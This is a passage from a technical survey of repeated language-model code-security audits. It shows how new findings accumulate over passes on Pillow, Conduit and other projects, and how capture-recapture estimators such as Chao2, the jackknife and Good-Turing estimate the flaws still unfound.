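The long-run shape of a yield curve therefore depends on the flaws with the smallest detection probabilities, and a handful of passes provides very little information about those. A flaw with a 1% chance of detection in each pass has less than a 10% chance of being found in ten passes. Schaeffer and colleagues faced the same difficulty with problems too hard to be solved even once in their sample, but they knew how many such problems there were because the benchmark listed them, while an auditor has no list of the flaws to be found.

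The curve can also flatten because the attempts are correlated, so that each new one counts for less than a full independent attempt. Levi shows that this explanation fits the published curves about equally well. In an audit, this could happen if all the passes reuse the same summary of the code. The passes would then share that summary's omissions, and the curve would flatten early even if the flaws were easy to find.

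### Ten identical scans of Pillow

The ten Pillow scans by Wu and colleagues at IBM Research are a good test of these models because little could vary between scans. Their harness uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to mark places in the code that need checking. On the chosen commit, the rules matched 30,594 places. A fixed filter removed 21,584 of those, and removing duplicates left 8,115 candidates. Every run sent these candidates, in the same 1,345 batches, to gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

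The ten runs reported between 125 and 147 findings each, with a mean of 134. Together they reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs, 132 in two to nine runs, and 55 in only one. The second run added 32 new findings and the third added 18, averaged over all subsets of the runs.

A typical run reported 55.3% of the union. If every finding had that same chance of appearing in each run, the union would have grown much faster than it did:

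| Runs | Average union | Share of the ten-run union | Share if every p were 0.553 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 | 184 | 75.8% | 91% |
| 5 | 208 | 85.7% | 98% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% | 100% |

The equal-p model does even worse on how often individual findings recurred. It predicts that about one finding would appear in all ten runs and about one in only one run, but Wu and colleagues counted 56 and 55. The Pillow results look more like the toy audit, with some findings that almost every run reports and many that most runs miss.

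The curve had not levelled off after ten runs. Fifty-five findings were singletons, reported by only one run, so the last run added 5.5 findings on average across the ten possible choices of last run. The gain ranged from one finding if run 7 or 10 came last to ten if run 5 did. A team that performed the runs in numbered order would have seen the tenth add one finding and might have concluded that the search was nearly over. Wu and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the findings this setup would eventually report were still missing.

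Across runs, the model switched between "buggy" and "false positive" on 509 candidates, which were concentrated in 153 of the 1,345 batches. When the verdict on one candidate changed, verdicts on others in its batch tended to change too. New findings can therefore arrive in clumps, so a single run with unusually many or few of them is weaker evidence about the trend than it would be if verdicts changed independently.

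Of the findings that several judgements supported within a single run, for example because different rules had led to the same place in the code, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of findings that rested on a single judgement. A team with only one pass can use the number of supporting judgements as a rough guide to which findings another pass would repeat, but not to which findings are true.

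None of the 243 findings is confirmed, because the repeated runs stopped before the stage that tries to trigger each flaw. The curve therefore shows how fast this setup runs out of new things to report, and most of the late findings could be false. The experiment also counts distinct locations rather than root causes.

Using the same candidate list for every run probably made the runs more alike than ordinary audits, in which an agent chooses what to read. Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, and those runs overlapped much less. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the two harnesses report findings at different stages.

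### Findings that match a scanner and findings that do not

The study by Tal and colleagues, at the security company Snyk, helps show whether findings in the long tail are the same kind as those in the stable core. They ran five Claude configurations and Snyk's conventional scanner, Snyk Code, five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications, for 300 runs in all. They divided the models' findings into those that matched one of the scanner's 44 findings and those that did not.

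Of the 158 matched findings (counted separately for each configuration), 134 appeared in all five runs. Even if the other 24 had appeared only once each, the average run would have found 88% of the 158.

The 161 unmatched findings behaved quite differently:

| Runs reporting the finding | Unmatched findings |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

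These five counts are enough to calculate the whole yield curve. Summed over the five configurations, the first run finds 71 unmatched findings on average, and the next four add 32.5, 23.1, 18.4 and 16 new ones. One run therefore finds 44% of the distinct unmatched findings that five runs produce, and the gains are shrinking only slowly by the fifth run.

The study can't show that real flaws recur and invented ones do not, because Snyk's own scanner defines the reference set, and "matched" means only that the scanner also reported the finding. One of the unmatched findings that recurred in all 25 model runs on their applications was the false SQL injection report about the function that only prints text. Another reported SQL injection in an application that inserts a task's ID directly into a real database query, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably a flaw that their scanner missed.

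Part of the contrast also comes from the matching rules. A model received credit for a reference finding if it reported the same type of vulnerability anywhere in the application, but unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also agreed on file and line. If a model found the same flaw in all five runs but pointed to a different line each time, it would look perfectly stable under the first rule and produce five singletons under the second.

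The long tail also came mostly from three of the five configurations, which produced 79 of the 80 findings that appeared in only one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort had 60 unmatched findings, 37 of them in only one run, while Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort had five, all of which appeared at least twice. A yield curve measured with one model, or even with one effort setting, therefore poorly predicts the curve for another.

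At medium effort, Opus 4.6 matched the same reference findings in all five runs, so its curve for those findings was flat from the first run. However, its recall against the scanner's findings was only 68%.

### Repeated passes over known flaws

False positives and doubtful matches matter less when researchers count only known vulnerabilities. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) did this in *HoF-Bench* with 95 CVEs in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They gave ten small, cheap models the files that contained each vulnerability, without describing it, and ran every model four times. A separate model then judged whether any report identified the vulnerability's code path, root cause, attack condition and impact.

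Averaged over all subsets of passes, one pass found 68% of the CVEs that the same model found in four. The three extra passes added between 12 and 20 CVEs per model. Pillow's curve is similar over the same range, with one run reporting about two-thirds of what four runs reported. The CVEs are all documented vulnerabilities, so accumulating false alarms can't be the only reason the number of distinct findings keeps growing slowly with repeated passes.

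Detection probabilities varied here as well. When a model found a CVE at least once, it found it in all four passes 38% of the time, compared with about 21% expected if all detection probabilities were equal. Simecek and colleagues also tried to predict each detection probability from one score for the model's strength and one for the CVE's difficulty. The fit improved greatly when they let the probability vary around that prediction, which suggests that some models are unusually good or bad at finding particular CVEs.

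Most of these tests are easier than a real audit. The models didn't have to find the right files, and the CVEs were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data. AISLE, the company behind the benchmark, had also found all 95 CVEs with its own language-model system, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that no such system has reported. Those flaws would lengthen the tail the most.

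Repeated runs can also reach a limit quickly. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) asked agents to reproduce 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The agents reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, for a combined total of 63 different vulnerabilities. A third attempt at the remaining 37 added one more, and further attempts added none.

Equal p fits these results well if it applies to only some of the flaws. Suppose about 65 of the 100 had an 83% chance of success per run and the rest had almost none. The expected gains over three runs would be 54, 9 and 1.5, very close to the actual gains. Most flaws were either within the agent's ability or outside it, so the later runs had few left to find. Each attempt in this study targeted a specific known flaw. An agent searching a whole codebase has many more ways to miss a flaw it can recognise, so this result is not a reason to expect a team's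 own audit to converge in three passes.

### Reports from practice

Companies that audit their own code with language models have said much less about how many bugs each pass finds. Cloudflare, which comes closest to reporting this, says a single run of its early audit prompt found only about half the bugs that several runs would catch, and the ones it found tended to be simpler. It also says that reruns of its later harness keep finding new bugs.

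"About half" is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs "several" means. In the same setup on Pillow, one run covered 81% of what two runs found, 73% of what three found, 64% of what five found and 55% of what ten found. On Conduit, Galea Curmi and Wilde found that an average run recovered roughly 68% to 91% of the flaws confirmed across a model's two runs. Those percentages would have been lower if further runs had found any new confirmed flaws.

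Measuring how fast new findings run out also requires knowing how much the runs overlap, which separate counts don't show. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, a test from 2025, mentions one application on which three identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 distinct findings. If those are separate totals, the combined number of distinct findings could be anywhere from 11, if the longest list contained the other two, to 20, if the lists had nothing in common. The rising numbers also don't mean that the audit was improving, since the runs were identical.

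The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. From this test, PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, concluded that variation between runs, normally a defect, can be an advantage in vulnerability research. The variation improves coverage, but someone still has to check every additional finding.

Larger efforts can be even harder to plot as a curve. *We Had 13 Engineers Spend Three Months Finding Vulnerabilities with LLMs* (Picard, 2026) describes an audit at Teleport, which makes software for controlling access to servers. The engineers found and fixed dozens of security bugs, including almost twice as many high-severity ones as in the previous two years combined. They worked on one component at a time with simple prompts, choosing each prompt after reading the previous answer. Picard reports that this worked better than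 the complicated harnesses they tried. But the engineers made no repeated passes to compare, so the total can't show whether the bugs were running out when the three months ended.

A team that does run identical passes can make its results useful to others with little extra work by publishing the number of passes, the rule it used to merge reports, and how many findings appeared in exactly one pass, exactly two, and so on. Anyone can calculate the averaged curve from those counts, as with the five numbers from Snyk, without seeing any unpatched vulnerabilities. Separate counts for confirmed and unconfirmed findings would also show whether later passes add real flaws or mostly false alarms.

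## Estimating the flaws not yet found from the overlap between passes

If two passes report nearly the same findings, the setup probably has few left to report. Less overlap suggests that more remain. Capture-recapture methods, which biologists use to count animals they can't see, turn this overlap into an estimate of the total. In an audit, that total is the setup's reachable population, which includes both true and false findings, rather than the number of flaws in the code.

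### Two passes

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the basic method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 41 frogs, puts a band on each and releases them. A week later, the biologist catches 62 frogs and finds bands on six. If the banded frogs have mixed with the rest, their share of the second catch should be about the same as their share of the whole pond:

m / n1 = n2 / N, or equally m / n2 = n1 / N

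Here N is the number of frogs in the pond, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of banded frogs in the second. Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

N = n1 × n2 / m

For the pond, 41 × 62 / 6 is about 424 frogs.

The answer depends heavily on m. With five banded frogs in the second catch it would be 508, with seven it would be 363, and with none the formula would divide by zero. Geer recommends a version with a correction for small samples, which statisticians call the Chapman estimator:

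N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 377 frogs.

In an audit, each pass is a catch and each distinct finding is a frog. On Conduit, the two Kimi K3 passes had 83 confirmed flaws each and 57 in common. The first pass therefore found 57 of the second pass's 83 flaws, or 69%. If it found the same share of all the confirmed flaws that Kimi K3 could reach, there are 83 / 0.69 of them, or about 121. The two passes together found 109, so about 12 remain. (The Chapman version also gives 121.)

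That estimate covers only one model. The final list for Conduit, which pools findings from many models and experiments, contains 841 true positives. Even if 121 is far too low, more passes with Kimi K3 would probably miss most of the flaws that other models found.

Geer lists the assumptions behind the frog estimate, and each has a counterpart in an audit:

- The population does not change between catches. Both passes must audit the same version of the code.
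- Catching and marking a frog does not change its behaviour. A pass must not see earlier results, which might lead it to repeat known findings or avoid them.
- Banded frogs mix completely with the others. The second pass must search all the code again, not just the parts that the first one neglected.
- Every frog is equally likely to be caught, banded or not. Every flaw must be equally easy to find.

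One pass may be more thorough than the other, because the two catches can differ in size. But the biologist must be able to recognise a band. If an auditor fails to merge two reports of one flaw, the overlap m is too small and the estimate too large, just as if a band had fallen off.

The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found, which is clearly untrue of repeated audits. In the earlier toy audit, with 50 easy flaws (p = 0.8) and 50 hard ones (p = 0.05), each pass finds 42.5 flaws on average and two passes have 32.1 in common. The estimate is 42.5 × 42.5 / 32.1, or about 56 flaws, when there are 100. It is too low because almost all of the overlap consists of easy flaws, which provides very little information about the hard ones.

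### More than two passes

With more passes, a team can count how many passes reported each finding. A finding that all ten passes reported is so easy to find that it reveals almost nothing about what they missed. The best guide is the findings that only one pass (singletons) or two passes (doubletons) reported, because they came closest to being missed. This is the main hypothesis of the statistical framework for software testing in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which holds that the rare things a search has found contain almost all the information about what it has not found.

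The Chao2 estimator uses exactly these counts:

N = S + ((T − 1) / T) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

S is the size of the union, T is the number of passes, and Q1 and Q2 are the numbers of singletons and doubletons. The second term estimates Q0, the number of findings that no pass has reported.

The formula follows from comparing the chances of being missed, found once and found twice. Suppose that all the findings have the same detection probability p. A finding can be a singleton in T ways, one for each pass, and each of those ways is p/(1 − p) times as likely as being missed by every pass. It can be a doubleton in T(T − 1)/2 ways, one for each pair of passes, and each of those is p/(1 − p) times as likely as any one way of being a singleton. On average, therefore:

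Q1 / Q0 = T × p/(1 − p)

Q2 / Q1 = ((T − 1) / 2) × p/(1 − p)

The team knows Q1 and Q2, so the second equation gives p/(1 − p). Putting that into the first gives Q0.

In the web application with three passes, S = 5, Q1 = 2 and Q2 = 2, so the estimate is 5 + (2/3) × 4/4, or 5.7. If there are no doubletons, the formula would divide by zero, so Q1 × (Q1 − 1)/2 usually replaces Q1²/(2 × Q2). With two passes of equal size, Chao2 gives the same answer as Lincoln-Petersen. For Kimi K3, both give 121.

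### Why the estimate is usually too low

If some flaws are harder to find than others, doubletons are on average easier to find than singletons, and singletons are easier to find than the flaws that every pass missed. The ratio of doubletons to singletons therefore overstates how easy the missed flaws are to find. A setup would have missed fewer flaws if they were that easy to find, so the estimate of Q0 is too low.

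Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace this result to a paper by Chao from 1987. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which states that (Σa²)(Σb²) is at least (Σab)². For each flaw, let a² be its chance of being missed by every pass and b² its chance of being a doubleton. The product ab is then proportional to its chance of being a singleton, and summing over all flaws gives:

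Q0 × Q2 ≥ ((T − 1) / (2T)) × Q1²

where each Q stands for its expected value. Dividing by Q2 turns the right-hand side into the Chao2 term. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* sets out the same argument for a closely related model, in which the number of times each item turns up follows a Poisson distribution.

The toy audit shows how far below the truth the estimate can be. The table puts the expected counts into the formula:

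| Passes | Singletons | Doubletons | Missing, by Chao2 | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 3.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 38.7 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 2.2 | 31.7 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

After three passes, a team using the estimate would expect two more flaws, although 43 remain. Most of the singletons and doubletons are then easy flaws that one or two passes happened to miss. By the tenth pass, nearly every easy flaw has turned up at least three times, so only hard flaws are still singletons or doubletons, and the estimate is almost exact. *A Modification of Chao's Lower Bound* (2018) explains that the equal-probability condition has to hold only for the singletons, the doubletons and the items not yet seen.

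More passes don't always solve the problem. If detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, some of the missing flaws are always much harder to find than the singletons. With 100 flaws in total and nine passes, the expected numbers of singletons, doubletons and missing flaws are all 10. The Chao2 estimate of the number missing is 4.4, and however many passes the team adds, the estimate stays slightly below half the true number.

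### The estimate for Pillow

Wu and colleagues applied Chao2 to their ten scans of Pillow, which reported 243 distinct findings, 55 of them only once. They estimate that the setup could report about 302 findings in total, so the ten scans had found 80.4% of them and missed about 59.

Working backwards from 302 gives about 23 doubletons. This number is a back-calculation, not a published count, but it reproduces the published results:

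243 + (9/10) × 55² / (2 × 23) = 302.2

With 22 doubletons the estimated total would be 305, and with 24 it would be 300. Based on the same counts, each run has about an 8.5% chance of detecting a rare finding.

Again using 23 doubletons, the standard approximation for the uncertainty of Chao2 gives a 95% interval of about 273 to 361. The interval accounts for chance variation in the counts but not for Chao2's tendency to underestimate when some flaws are easier to detect than others, so the true total may well be above 361.

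On the published averages, three Pillow runs produced 184 distinct findings, of which about 54 appeared in only one run and about 42 in exactly two. This gives a Chao2 estimate of roughly 208 findings in total. Five runs reached that number, and ten exceeded it by 35.

The figure of 302 is an estimate of how many findings this setup would ever report, not of how many vulnerabilities Pillow has. If it is correct, the ten runs had together produced about 80% of those findings, but they had reported only four (19%) of the 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. A typical run reported one of the 21.

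### What the next pass will add

A team deciding whether to run an eleventh scan may care more about how many new findings it would add than about the total. A direct estimate from the first ten scans is Q1/T, or 5.5, which is the number of new findings the last scan added, averaged over all possible orders of the ten.

The eleventh run's findings would be checked against ten earlier runs instead of nine, so it should add slightly fewer new ones. In general, Q1/T estimates an upper limit on the average number of new findings expected from the next pass, which is five or six for Pillow. Any one run may add more.

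This is the idea behind the Good-Turing estimator. In its original form, each observation belongs to only one kind, and the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

Because an audit pass reports many findings at once, Böhme gives a second version that divides the singletons by all the marks in the incidence table. The ten Pillow runs made 1,343 marks, and 55/1,343 is 4.1%. About 96% of the findings in an eleventh run would be repeats, although the ten runs had found only about 80% of the reachable population. Frequently recurring findings make up a larger share of each list than of that population. For example, the 56 findings that appeared in every run make up about 42% of an average list but less than a fifth of the estimated population of 302. A team that judged completeness by the share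 of repeats in its latest pass would therefore overestimate it.

To look more than one pass ahead, Böhme combines the singletons with an estimate of Q0. The expected number of new findings in k further passes is:

Q0 × [1 − (1 − Q1 / (T × Q0 + Q1))^k]

For Pillow, with Q0 at 59, this gives 5 new findings in the next run, 21 in the next five and 35 in the next ten. Reaching 90% of the estimated total would take about eight more runs. Ecologists usually avoid forecasting beyond twice the original sample, which here means run 20. Forecasts for later runs depend more on Q0, so they are more likely to be too low.

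Böhme's example comes from fuzzing, where each test input is a sample and each path through the program is a species. After 12 hours of testing the image library libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had been followed by just one input. The Good-Turing estimate was one new path every minute and a half, but AFL's display showed that the last one had appeared 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, only 95 such paths remained and the estimate was one new path every 15 minutes, but the last one had appeared 31 seconds earlier. The time since the last discovery was misleading both times, and the yield of the last pass can be misleading in an audit for the same reason.

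The same campaign shows that the estimated total can be too high as well as too low. The estimate from Böhme's counts was almost 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week, fuzzing had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. Part of the error arose because AFL builds new inputs from those that have already reached new paths, which changes the detection probabilities as it runs. Chance can also make an estimate too high, because Chao2 is a lower bound only on average.

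### The jackknife

The jackknife estimator starts by leaving out one pass at a time. On average, this reduces the union by Q1/T. If the number of missing findings is inversely proportional to the number of passes, that reduction is enough to calculate how many are missing, and the total is:

N = S + ((T − 1) / T) × Q1

For Pillow, this is 243 + 0.9 × 55, or 292.5. A second-order version also uses the doubletons:

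N = S + ((2T − 3) / T) × Q1 − ((T − 2)² / (T × (T − 1))) × Q2

It gives 320 with the back-calculated 23 doubletons. The three estimates for Pillow range from 50 to 77 missing findings. They all use the same few counts, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them.

The better method depends on how the detection probabilities are distributed. For 100 flaws with evenly spread probabilities and nine passes, the first-order jackknife estimates 8.9 missing flaws, much closer to the true 10 than Chao2's 4.4. In the toy audit, it estimates 14 missing flaws after ten passes, while Chao2 correctly estimates 30. The first-order jackknife's estimate of missing flaws can't exceed the number of singletons, so it is much too low when a few passes have only begun to find a large group of hard flaws. But it is less volatile than Chao2, because it doesn't divide by the number of doubletons,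 which may be very small.

### When the team fixes flaws between passes

Some teams repair the flaws from one pass before they start the next, so the two passes have no overlap to count. The removal method uses the fall in the number of findings instead. If the first pass finds n1 of N flaws and the team repairs them all, N − n1 remain. A second pass of equal effort should find the same share of those, so n2 = (n1/N) × (N − n1), and therefore:

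N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, an article from the bug-bounty company HackerOne, Aggarwal and Singh give an example with two penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its flaws. The first team finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, so the estimated total is 80²/20, or 320. By this estimate, each test found a quarter of the flaws present when it began, and 180 remain.

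The drop from n1 to n2 is, on average, the overlap that two identical passes would have had without the repairs. The removal method therefore has the same bias as the two-sample estimate, and it also gives 56 flaws instead of 100 for the toy audit. But it is less precise, because it infers the overlap from the difference between two totals that each vary by chance. The estimate would have been 640 if the second team had found 70 flaws, and 213 if it had found 50. Even without repairs, the totals for identical Pillow runs ranged from 125 to 147. If the second pass finds as many flaws as the first, the method gives no usable answer.

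False positives can reappear in the second pass because there is nothing to repair. Unless the team keeps a list of rejected findings and discards repeats, false positives count in both n1 and n2 and raise the estimate. A repair may also introduce a new flaw, which the team will count in the second pass as if it had existed during the first.

Aggarwal and Singh also imagine an AI system that reports 800 findings and then 720, which gives an estimate of 8,000. They use the 25-fold increase to illustrate their view that vulnerabilities were always plentiful but earlier methods found too few to show it. The numbers are hypothetical, so they are not evidence for that view. Even with real numbers, the larger estimate would cover everything the AI system could report, including any false positives that nobody had rejected.

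### How the methods reached software

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects before testing. If testers find half of the planted defects, they have presumably found about half of the real ones. But planted defects tend to be easier to find. In 1973, Basin added a second tester and used the first tester's findings in place of planted defects, much as an auditor does with two passes.

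Researchers first applied capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). In these inspections, several people read the same document for mistakes. In early work on design documents, Eick and colleagues did not know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The estimates agreed with the inspectors' intuitions, but that is only weak evidence that they were accurate.

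Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, used simulations to study what happens when the methods' assumptions fail. They recommended dividing faults into groups that are about equally easy to find and estimating each group separately, provided that each group includes some faults that more than one reviewer found.

In 1995, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried a similar approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, using a text with spelling and grammatical errors. The ordinary estimate was too low. Separating the errors that more than 40% of readers found from the rest improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Putting the errors that only one reader found in a separate group made it too high.

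Briand and colleagues compared estimators from four models, which differ in what may vary:

- M0: every inspector has the same chance of finding every defect.
- Mt: inspectors differ in ability, but all defects are equally easy to find.
- Mh: defects differ in difficulty, but all inspectors are equally able.
- Mth: both inspectors and defects differ.

Geer's column swaps the definitions of Mh and Mt. Repeated passes with an unchanged setup fit Mh best, since only the flaws differ in how easily they are found. Lincoln-Petersen assumes Mt, while Chao2 and the jackknife assume Mh. Mth fits combined passes from different language models.

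Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on inspections in which six to eight professionals at a NASA centre read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They recommended the jackknife, but found that with fewer than four inspectors every estimator was inaccurate and the estimates could be much too low. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most of the evaluations they reviewed also favoured the jackknife.

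In 2015, Geer suggested using capture-recapture to study undiscovered vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier had asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that fixing each one makes software noticeably safer, or so dense that fixing one makes hardly any difference. Geer knew of nobody who had used the method to find out, and suggested commissioning at least three independent penetration tests of the same target. He also suggested treating a product's patches as a removal experiment. If patches kept appearing at a steady rate, the flaws might be too numerous for repairs to deplete.

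Böhme's 2018 work introduced the species estimators to fuzzing, where a computer can take millions of samples in minutes. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes a practical need for them. A security company sold a fuzzer for certifying medical devices, but the certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Language models have since made it practical to repeat whole audits. The ten Pillow scans resemble the experiment Geer proposed, although ten runs of one model are much less varied than three teams of testers.

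### What to record

All of these estimates need only a few counts:

| Method | Counts needed | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln-Petersen | Findings in each of two passes, and findings in both | n1 × n2 / m | 121 confirmed flaws for Kimi K3 on Conduit |
| Chao2 | Passes, union, singletons, doubletons | S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q1²/(2 × Q2) | 302 findings for Pillow |
| First-order jackknife | Passes, union, singletons | S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q1 | 292.5 findings for Pillow |
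| Good-Turing | Passes, singletons | Q1/T new findings in the next pass, at most | 5.5 for Pillow |
| Removal | Findings in each pass, in order, with repairs between them | n1² / (n1 − n2) | 320 flaws from catches of 80 and 60 |

A complete incidence table supplies all the counts for every method except removal. For removal, the team also needs to record which version of the code each pass audited, which findings the team repaired before the next pass and which it rejected.

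The original reports are also worth keeping, because a single merging decision can noticeably change the result. If two of Pillow's 55 singletons described the same flaw, the union would fall to 242, with 53 singletons and, using the back-calculated figure, 24 doubletons. The Chao2 estimate would fall from 302 to 295.

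## Testing whether the estimate can be trusted

A capture-recapture estimate can be badly wrong without looking wrong. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method where the true totals were known. The test estimated the number of actions by AI agents, such as changes to a database, using incomplete records of those actions as the catches. In one simulation, the logs lost certain actions 20% more often than the rest, and the third record could not show those actions either. The 95% interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people should check the method's conditions by reviewing how the records were made, because the estimate itself does not show whether those conditions hold.

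For an audit, the conditions and the usual direction of error are:

| Assumption | How it fails | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detection probability | Some flaws are harder to find than others | Too low |
| Independent passes | Something makes the passes miss the same flaws | Too low |
| Independent passes | A pass avoids what earlier passes reported | Too high |
| Unchanged code | The team repairs or adds flaws between passes | Usually too high |
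| Correct merging | Reports of one flaw stay in separate rows | Too high |
| Correct merging | Reports of different flaws share a row | Usually too low |
| Real flaws only | The incidence table includes false positives | Too high as a count of flaws |

Several of these can fail in the same audit, and nothing guarantees that the errors cancel out.

### Assumptions about the passes

No team can make all flaws equally easy to find, and the chance of finding one can depend on what else is in the file. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one, but 39% in C files that had nine.

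This is a particular problem for the removal method, because repairing some flaws may make the others easier to find. In a file with nine flaws, the model would find 3.47 on average. If the team repaired those, about 5.5 would remain. If the model then found 44% of them, as it did in files with five flaws, the second pass would find 2.44. The removal formula would then give a total of almost 12 flaws instead of nine.

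Passes are not independent if something makes them miss the same flaws. Theodoro created this situation by replaying recorded agent sessions and, in each run, shutting down the relays for two logs at the same time. Both logs lost actions during the same outage, so the overlap between them revealed little about what both had missed. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and the estimates were on average 54 too low.

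Adding a record that the outage could not affect, the final state of the environment, raised the success rate to 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded 23 other runs for technical reasons. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate from 97% to 90%.)

In an audit, a shared summary of the code could have the same effect as the outage, because the estimate would not include the flaws in any module the summary left out.

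The opposite problem arises when an item found in one catch is less likely to appear in the other. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to estimate the number of citations by treating those made by label and those made by name as two catches. Only 21.4% of the citations by label also appeared by name. But an author needs only one of the two ways to cite something, so the small overlap did not mean that most citations were missing. A harness that tells each pass to skip known findings also makes the overlap too small.

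Repairing flaws between passes has a similar effect. Suppose the code contains 100 flaws and each pass has a 50% chance of finding each one. The first pass finds 50, and the team repairs 20 of them. The second pass finds 40 of the remaining 80, including 15 that the first pass also found. The two-sample estimate is 50 × 40 / 15, or about 133, which is more than either version of the code contained.

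### Two runs of 24 setups on Conduit

In the Conduit study, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 setups twice each with the same audit prompt, which gives 24 pairs of passes for testing the two-sample estimate. A setup is a model together with the agent program that ran it. For example, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and most of the open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works through a command line. Differences between setups are therefore not due to the models alone.

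The 48 passes found 265 confirmed security root causes and 511 ordinary bugs. After review, 29 of the security flaws were rated critical and 62 high, though Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that models tend to overstate severity.

No setup came close to finding all 265 flaws. GLM-5.3 did best, finding 160 (60.4%) over its two runs. Of the 265 flaws, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model.

To compare the two runs of a setup, the study uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings in both runs divided by the number in at least one. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. Seven of the 24 setups show the range:

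| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Jaccard index | Union | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 0.62 | 130 | 137 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108 | 84 | 62 | 0.48 | 130 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 82 | 45 | 0.41 | 109 | 131 |
| Opus 4.8 | 35 | 64 | 31 | 0.46 | 68 | 72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 | 23 | 23 |
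| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 17 | 22 |

The estimated totals come from applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the published counts and are not themselves published results. All 24 estimates are below 265, ranging from 22 to 178 with a median of about 106.

Gemma-4-31B had the highest overlap of any setup and almost the lowest yield. Its second run repeated everything from the first and added four findings, so the formula gives a total of 23, the number already found. A team that used only this model might conclude that the audit was complete, although the other models found another 242 confirmed flaws.

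Comparing these estimates with 265 does not prove any of them wrong, because each covers only the flaws that one setup can find. The estimate of 178 for GLM-5.3 may be right if the model cannot find any of the other 87 flaws, or too low if it can find some of them with difficulty. Two runs are not enough to tell which.

Three of the pairs are also not exact repeats. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ran at high effort the first time and at maximum effort the second, and Qwen 3.8's second pass used a different hosting provider and a different way of calling tools. The formula still works if one pass is more thorough than the other, but not if the flaws that are easy to find differ between passes.

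Conduit has more flaws than the 265. The study's other experiments and a review of reports the models had rejected produced 65 confirmed flaws and bugs that none of the 48 passes had included in their final output. Models had reported 27 of these and then dismissed them on recheck.

Those 65 later discoveries allow a rough check of an estimate across models. The 48 passes found 776 flaws and bugs, 219 of which were found by only one model. If each model's two runs count as one sample, the first-order jackknife estimates a total of about 986, which leaves 210 still to be found. The 65 are consistent with that, but also with a much larger number.

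### Early estimates on Pillow

Pillow allows a more direct test, because ten runs of one setup show some of what the first two missed. An average run reported 134 findings and an average pair had 102 in common, so the two-sample estimate is 134² / 102, or about 176. Three runs together found 184 distinct findings on average, already more than the estimate, and all ten found 243. After two runs, a team using the estimate would have expected about ten more findings, but the next eight runs added 77.

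If the estimate for GLM-5.3 on Conduit is too low by the same proportion, that setup could reach at least 246 flaws instead of 178, close to the 265 that all the models found. The harnesses are too different for this to be a prediction, but the possibility makes the gap between 178 and 265 an unreliable measure of what GLM-5.3 can't find.

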